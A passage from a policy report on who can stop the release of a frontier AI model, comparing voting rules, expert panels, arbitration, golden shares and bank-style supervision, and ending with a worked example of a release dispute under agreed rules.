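An overseer may also end up serving someone other than the public. The drift argument predicts that she will give way to the company, and the overlap between OpenAI's two boards and evaluators' fear of losing access make that more likely. Fried and Reiter worry about capture by a cause. They accuse the Ben & Jerry's directors of using their power to obstruct Unilever as a way to get money for groups they favoured. Mittal also ran a nonprofit that received support from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, where she was a trustee. Paying an overseer in shares would make her more likely to give way to the company, and letting her choose her own successors without review does nothing to prevent capture by a cause. Public officials face both pressures, from companies that lobby them and from the politicians who appoint them.

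Supporters of a veto often say that a wrong stop is easier to undo than a wrong release. This is clearly true of published weights, but less true of a model that the company can still withdraw. A stop can also have lasting effects if the company fights it. Unilever's transfer to Zinger was permanent, and three of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats. The easiest power to defend is therefore a short delay before release, on grounds that the company accepted in advance. A company that expects the delay to end within weeks has less reason to get rid of the overseer.

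## What rules could settle a dispute before it starts?

A company and its overseer are more likely to agree on a fair rule before a dispute starts, when neither can predict which side it will be on. Once they are arguing about a particular model, each knows which rule would let it win.

### How many objections should stop a release?

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Three reviewers independently examine every model a company wants to release. Each wrongly objects to a safe model 10% of the time and misses a dangerous one 30% of the time.

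If one objection stops a release, a safe model is released only when all three reviewers approve it. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%, so the rule stops 27.1% of safe models. A dangerous model is released only when all three miss the danger, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time.

If the rule requires two objections to block a release, a safe model is blocked when exactly two of the three reviewers are wrong (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%) or all three are (0.1%), a total of 2.8%. A dangerous model is released when all three miss the danger (2.7%) or only one notices it (3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 18.9%), a total of 21.6%.

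If all three must object, the rule stops only 0.1% of safe models. But all three object to a dangerous model just 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time, so 65.7% of dangerous models get through.

The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and what mistakes cost. Suppose one model in twenty is dangerous. Over 1,000 models, requiring one objection instead of two to stop a model would stop about 9 more dangerous models and about 231 more safe ones, so about 4% of the extra stops would be correct. At the invented costs used earlier, $10 billion for a stop and $1 trillion for a disaster, the stricter rule is worth having unless there is more than about a 75% chance that a rival would cause the same harm anyway.

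This multiplication assumes that one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. In practice, the reviewers may all read the same company summary or run the same flawed test. The last two columns show the results if, for reasons like these, the reviewers reach the same verdict half the time and judge independently otherwise.

| Objections needed | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped, half shared | Dangerous models released, half shared |
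|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 27.1% | 2.7% | 19% | 16% |
| Two | 2.8% | 21.6% | 6% | 26% |
| Three | 0.1% | 65.7% | 5% | 48% |

Under the one-objection rule, six times as many dangerous models get through if the reviewers share information half the time. If they always share it, the company effectively has one reviewer, and the rates are 10% and 30% whichever rule it chooses. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise count an AI model and the model checking it as a single witness.

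Shared incentives can make every reviewer less likely to catch dangerous models. If three reviewers all want the company to invite them back, and each therefore misses a random half of dangerous models, 12.5% get through even when one objection is enough to block a model. NASA's rule for software that could kill astronauts addresses this problem by giving the checking team its own methods, managers and budget.

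A company can check its own records for signs that its reviewers are not independent. Independent reviewers with the original error rates would disagree on 27% of safe models and 63% of dangerous ones, so reviewers who never disagree are probably not independent. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a Talmudic rule that acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict, because nobody on the court was still looking for arguments in his favour.

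### Casting votes and weighted votes

A casting vote lets whoever holds it decide a tie. The holder is usually the chair, or the chief executive under the charter Anthropic used before its listing, so the vote tends to help management. A board could instead give it to the director who chairs its safety committee.

A company that wants its safety director to have a veto should put it in the charter, or the other directors may get a court to ignore it during a dispute. Under the Delaware Code, a majority of the directors present normally decides, but a company's charter can give some directors more votes than others. LexPlug's *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann* summarises a case in which a Delaware judge held that a chairman's tie-breaking vote in the bylaws was invalid unless the charter granted it too. A veto for one director in a company's financing documents may also count as unequal voting,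 according to Mintz's *CAUTION* (2019), a law firm's note.

A weighted vote can let one director outvote all the others. Mira Murati, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, was close to raising $2 billion in spring 2025. The Information reported that documents shown to investors gave her a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes plus one. On a five-member board, she would have five votes to the other directors' combined four. Palazzolo's *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage* gives takeover offers and the firing of executives as examples of what she would control.

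Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals*, found investors divided over letting one founder win every board vote. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures defended the arrangement because each round of funding tends to add investors to a board until they control it. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that it leaves the other directors with no real role in major decisions. Both points are fair, because a cautious founder could use this power to resist investors who want a faster release, but the other directors could not restrain a reckless founder.

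It is unclear whether Murati's final agreement included the vote or whether it still applies. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reports that by September 2026 the company was in talks to raise at least another $1 billion, which would give investors a chance to renegotiate. Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026) quotes Murati as saying, about OpenAI, that governance "should not hinge on one person". That principle is hard to reconcile with a vote that outweighs the rest of the board.

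### An expert panel: Microsoft and OpenAI

When a dispute depends on a question of fact, the parties can agree to let outside experts answer it. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to have such experts determine whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so a great deal of money depended on deciding when that had happened. Originally, only OpenAI could trigger this clause, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*. The companies later tried to make the test more concrete. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report that their 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate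 the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. A dispute over profits would be easier to settle than one over intelligence, but the definition measured commercial value, so a brilliant system with no profitable use would have failed the test.

On 28 October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI (2025) listed what depended on it:

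| Microsoft's right | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Exclusive access to OpenAI's technology, and exclusive hosting of its programming interface | AGI |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | The panel's verification |
| Use of OpenAI's confidential research methods | The panel's verification or 2030, whichever came first |
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | 2032, with or without AGI |

The expert panel protected Microsoft, which would have kept its revenue share while the experts deliberated. The panel could not have stopped OpenAI from training or releasing anything, and it had nothing to verify unless OpenAI declared AGI. OpenAI did not announce who would choose the experts, how long they would have, or what would happen if they disagreed.

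The panel seems to have lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. On 27 April they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's announcement does not mention the panel. Willison infers that the clause no longer applies, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that no panel remains to declare AGI. They are probably right, although the announcement also does not mention Microsoft's rights to research methods, which could still depend on whether AGI is verified before 2030.

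The companies made the change for commercial reasons. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon, and Microsoft was concerned that this would break its contract with OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Replacing an uncertain event with a date and a cap made sense for both companies, but it also showed how easily two parties can abolish a panel that has become inconvenient. A safety panel would need protection from this, such as a requirement for a third party's consent, like the one in OpenAI's memorandum with California.

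A release panel would also need a question that experts can answer. They could more easily decide whether untrained volunteers using the model completed a particular step towards a biological weapon at a rate above a limit set in advance. Asking them whether the model is safe enough would invite them to repeat the directors' argument.

### Arbitration and golden shares

Arbitration is better suited to disagreements about what a contract requires. The parties choose a private judge and promise to obey the decision. If the loser refuses, the winner can ask a court to enforce the decision, and American judges can set it aside only on narrow grounds such as bias or corruption. Some arbitration bodies can appoint an emergency arbitrator within a day or so, which matters when a release is due within a week.

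Arbitration hearings are usually private, so an evaluator could present secret test results, but the public might never learn that the company had disputed her warning. On balance this favours the company, since publicity is often the evaluator's strongest means of pressure. An arbitrator also has to apply the contract as written. In the dispute over Ben & Jerry's donations, for example, the arbitrator considered only whether Unilever had acted reasonably.

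If the parties disagree about the length of a delay, they could borrow a method from baseball, where a player and a team each propose a salary and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. Suppose an evaluator wants twelve more weeks of testing and the company offers two. Each has a reason to moderate its proposal, because the arbitrator will probably reject the less reasonable one. The method doesn't help decide whether to release a model at all, because the parties have no middle ground to move towards.

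A golden share gives a government a veto over certain decisions without making it a major owner. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, it gave the US government a golden share that carries no claim on profits. U.S. Steel now needs the president's consent for decisions such as moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh or transferring jobs abroad. That September, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that it dropped the plan after the administration threatened to use the share.

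Officials could use a golden share in an AI developer quickly, without having to prove to a judge that a model was dangerous. It would also favour whichever politicians were in office. If Pete Hegseth had held one in Anthropic, he could have threatened to block unrelated releases until the company dropped its limits on military use. A safer version would apply only to models that fail a published test, and would lapse after a few years unless both sides renewed it.

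### How bank supervisors escalate

All of these devices produce a single decision for one side or the other. Bank supervisors have powers of increasing severity, so they can respond to a small problem without closing the bank. The last column of this table lists possible equivalents for an AI developer.

| Step | At a bank | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Explain an unusual loss | Explain an unusual test result |
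| Warning | A letter demanding improvement | The same |
| Order | Raise more capital or stop paying dividends | Repair a safeguard before adding users |
| Restriction | Freeze a product | Hold back a model or limit the size of training runs |
| Last resort | Withdraw the licence | Stop the company from running advanced models |

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that bank supervisors use the lower steps of their enforcement ladder a thousand times for every use of the top one. Banks answer supervisors' letters because they know an order may follow. The state or an industry levy funds the supervisors, so a bank cannot respond to bad news by cancelling their contract. Dario Amodei cited bank supervision as a model for embedded evaluators, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that his plan provides only access, without the independent pay, the enforcement ladder or the power to act.

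Credit Suisse is a warning about powers that go unused. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had criticised the bank for years. By its own count, it made 108 on-site inspections between 2018 and 2022 and found 382 matters that needed action. It used many of its powers but never its last resort. Customers eventually lost confidence and withdrew their money, and over a weekend in March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged for a rival, UBS, to take over the bank.

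Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that a supervisor must use its powers as well as hold them. But withdrawing the licence of a bank as large as Credit Suisse could have caused the collapse that FINMA was trying to prevent, and the bank's managers presumably knew that. FINMA later asked for stronger powers, including the right to fine banks. It probably needed stronger measures short of withdrawing a licence. A regulator whose only real power was to shut down OpenAI would be similarly reluctant to use it, because hospitals and businesses would lose tools they rely on. It would need the power to restrict one model while leaving the others running.

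Some banks accepted oversight before a law required it. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, which settled payments among its members, examined any member that was the subject of rumours, published its findings, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Expulsion was a serious penalty because a bank needed the others to do business. AI developers don't depend on one another in this way, but Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers and cloud providers could require developers to accept supervision as a condition of doing business.

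### The proposals in "Who Can Say No?"

"Who Can Say No?" (Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that a named person own every consequential decision at an AI developer. Before anyone acts on the decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse course. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary that named the person responsible but, to protect junior staff, not the objectors.

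The record would cover decisions made long before a release, such as which incidents to treat as minor. Under the proposal, one person at OpenAI would have signed the decision to let the hacking test continue in June 2026 and answered any objection in writing. Reviewers would later judge whether that person had dealt properly with the warning, as well as whether the outcome was bad. If they judged only the outcome, managers might avoid difficult decisions to protect their records, like surgeons who refuse very sick patients to keep their death rates low.

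The supervisor would be a team inside the company with an employee's access and the right to halt three things: a training run above a certain size, the release of a model above a certain level of ability, and the use of autonomous agents outside an isolated test environment. The person with this authority would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss her. All participating developers would pay into a common fund managed by an independent body, which does not exist yet. No contributor could provide more than 20% of the money, so the fund would need at least five contributors.

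The paper's last proposal is to publish how long the company took to build each new generation of model and how long an independent team took to check it. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days. If one team needed 150 days to check each model, it would fall 40 days further behind with every release. After three releases it would be 120 days behind, which is longer than the time between releases.

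Publishing the times would expose this backlog, but it would not prove that any model was dangerous, and a fast check can still be a good one. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want each company to commit in advance to finishing specific checks before the next important step. If a rule had required OpenAI to explain the unauthorised traffic of May 2026 before starting another large test, the Hugging Face attack might not have happened.

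### What one company could do alone

A company could publish the two times, summaries of its decisions and a map of who holds each power without waiting for competitors. None of this would require it to slow down or reveal how its models work. Its lawyers might still object, because a signed record that an executive overrode a warning would be strong evidence for anyone who later sued. A company that measured the times itself could also start timing a training run late, or call a review finished when it was not.

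Internal auditors who report to the board could catch some of this. Gomez and colleagues find that audits of governance, such as release approvals and overrides, cost less than audits of the models and stay useful for longer. The auditors could tell directors that executives had skipped a review, but the directors would decide whether to act.

A single company can also let outsiders make binding decisions if the subject is narrow enough. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier) gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. An advisory board is easier to bypass. Axon, which makes Tasers, did not consult its ethics board before announcing plans in 2022 for Taser-equipped drones in schools, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned.

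Stopping a frontier model costs far more than removing a post, and a company that was the only one to accept such a rule could lose ground to competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers sign a contract that takes effect only once an agreed number have joined, as many treaties do. They admit that a developer facing an expensive stop might withdraw or move its work abroad, so they expect that a law will eventually be needed.

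They also acknowledge that their measures are unproven. They say the fifty older practices they collected, from football referees to ship quarantine, are illustrations, not evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may gain if companies adopt the idea. The case for first trying the measures that need few resources is that even a failed attempt would produce some of the missing evidence.

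### One release dispute under agreed rules

In the invented case from the beginning of this report, an evaluator finds that a new model helps amateurs work towards a biological weapon. The chief executive wants to release the model in a week, and the board splits three to three. Suppose the company had already signed a contract with the terms below. They follow Rosenbacke and colleagues' outline for such a contract, but the periods and numbers are illustrative.

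| Question | Agreed rule |
|---|---|
| Who may stop the release? | Any one of three outside reviewers for 10 days; two of them for up to 45 |
| On what evidence? | A written explanation at first; after 10 days, a repeatable test showing that the model exceeds a limit the company published before training |
| Who can extend the stop? | Only the independent body |
| Who hears an appeal? | Three experts, one chosen by the company, one by the independent body and one by the other two, within 14 days |
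| What happens meanwhile? | No release; staff may use the model only to test and repair it |
| Who can dismiss a reviewer? | Only the independent body, for misconduct or incompetence, and never during a dispute she started |

The evaluator objects on Monday, a week before the planned release. The release can be stopped without the directors' approval, so their tie no longer matters. A second reviewer repeats the experiment with her own volunteers, because she might repeat the first reviewer's mistakes if she only read the report.

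If the second and third reviewers find no danger, the stop ends on day 10 and the company releases the model three days late. With the error rates from the voting example, exactly one reviewer would object to about 24% of safe models (3 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 24.3%), causing a short delay like this. Only 2.8% would face a longer delay. However, a dangerous model would also go on sale after 10 days if only one reviewer had recognised the danger.

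If the second reviewer confirms the result, the stop continues and the company appeals on day 10. The experts must decide by day 24 whether the test was sound and whether the model exceeded the limit. If they side with the company, it can release the model 17 days late. If they side with the reviewers, the company has until day 45 to repair the safeguards and pass the test. After that, the independent body decides whether to extend the stop.

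The chief executive might release the model on day 7 despite a stop. A judge would then have to check only that a reviewer had signed the stop and that it had not expired. The company could make such a release harder by giving the reviewers a share of the key that unlocks the model.

He could also try to end the whole contract, which would remove the reviewer without dismissing her. The contract should therefore require a year's notice, and any stop already in force should continue after the contract ends.
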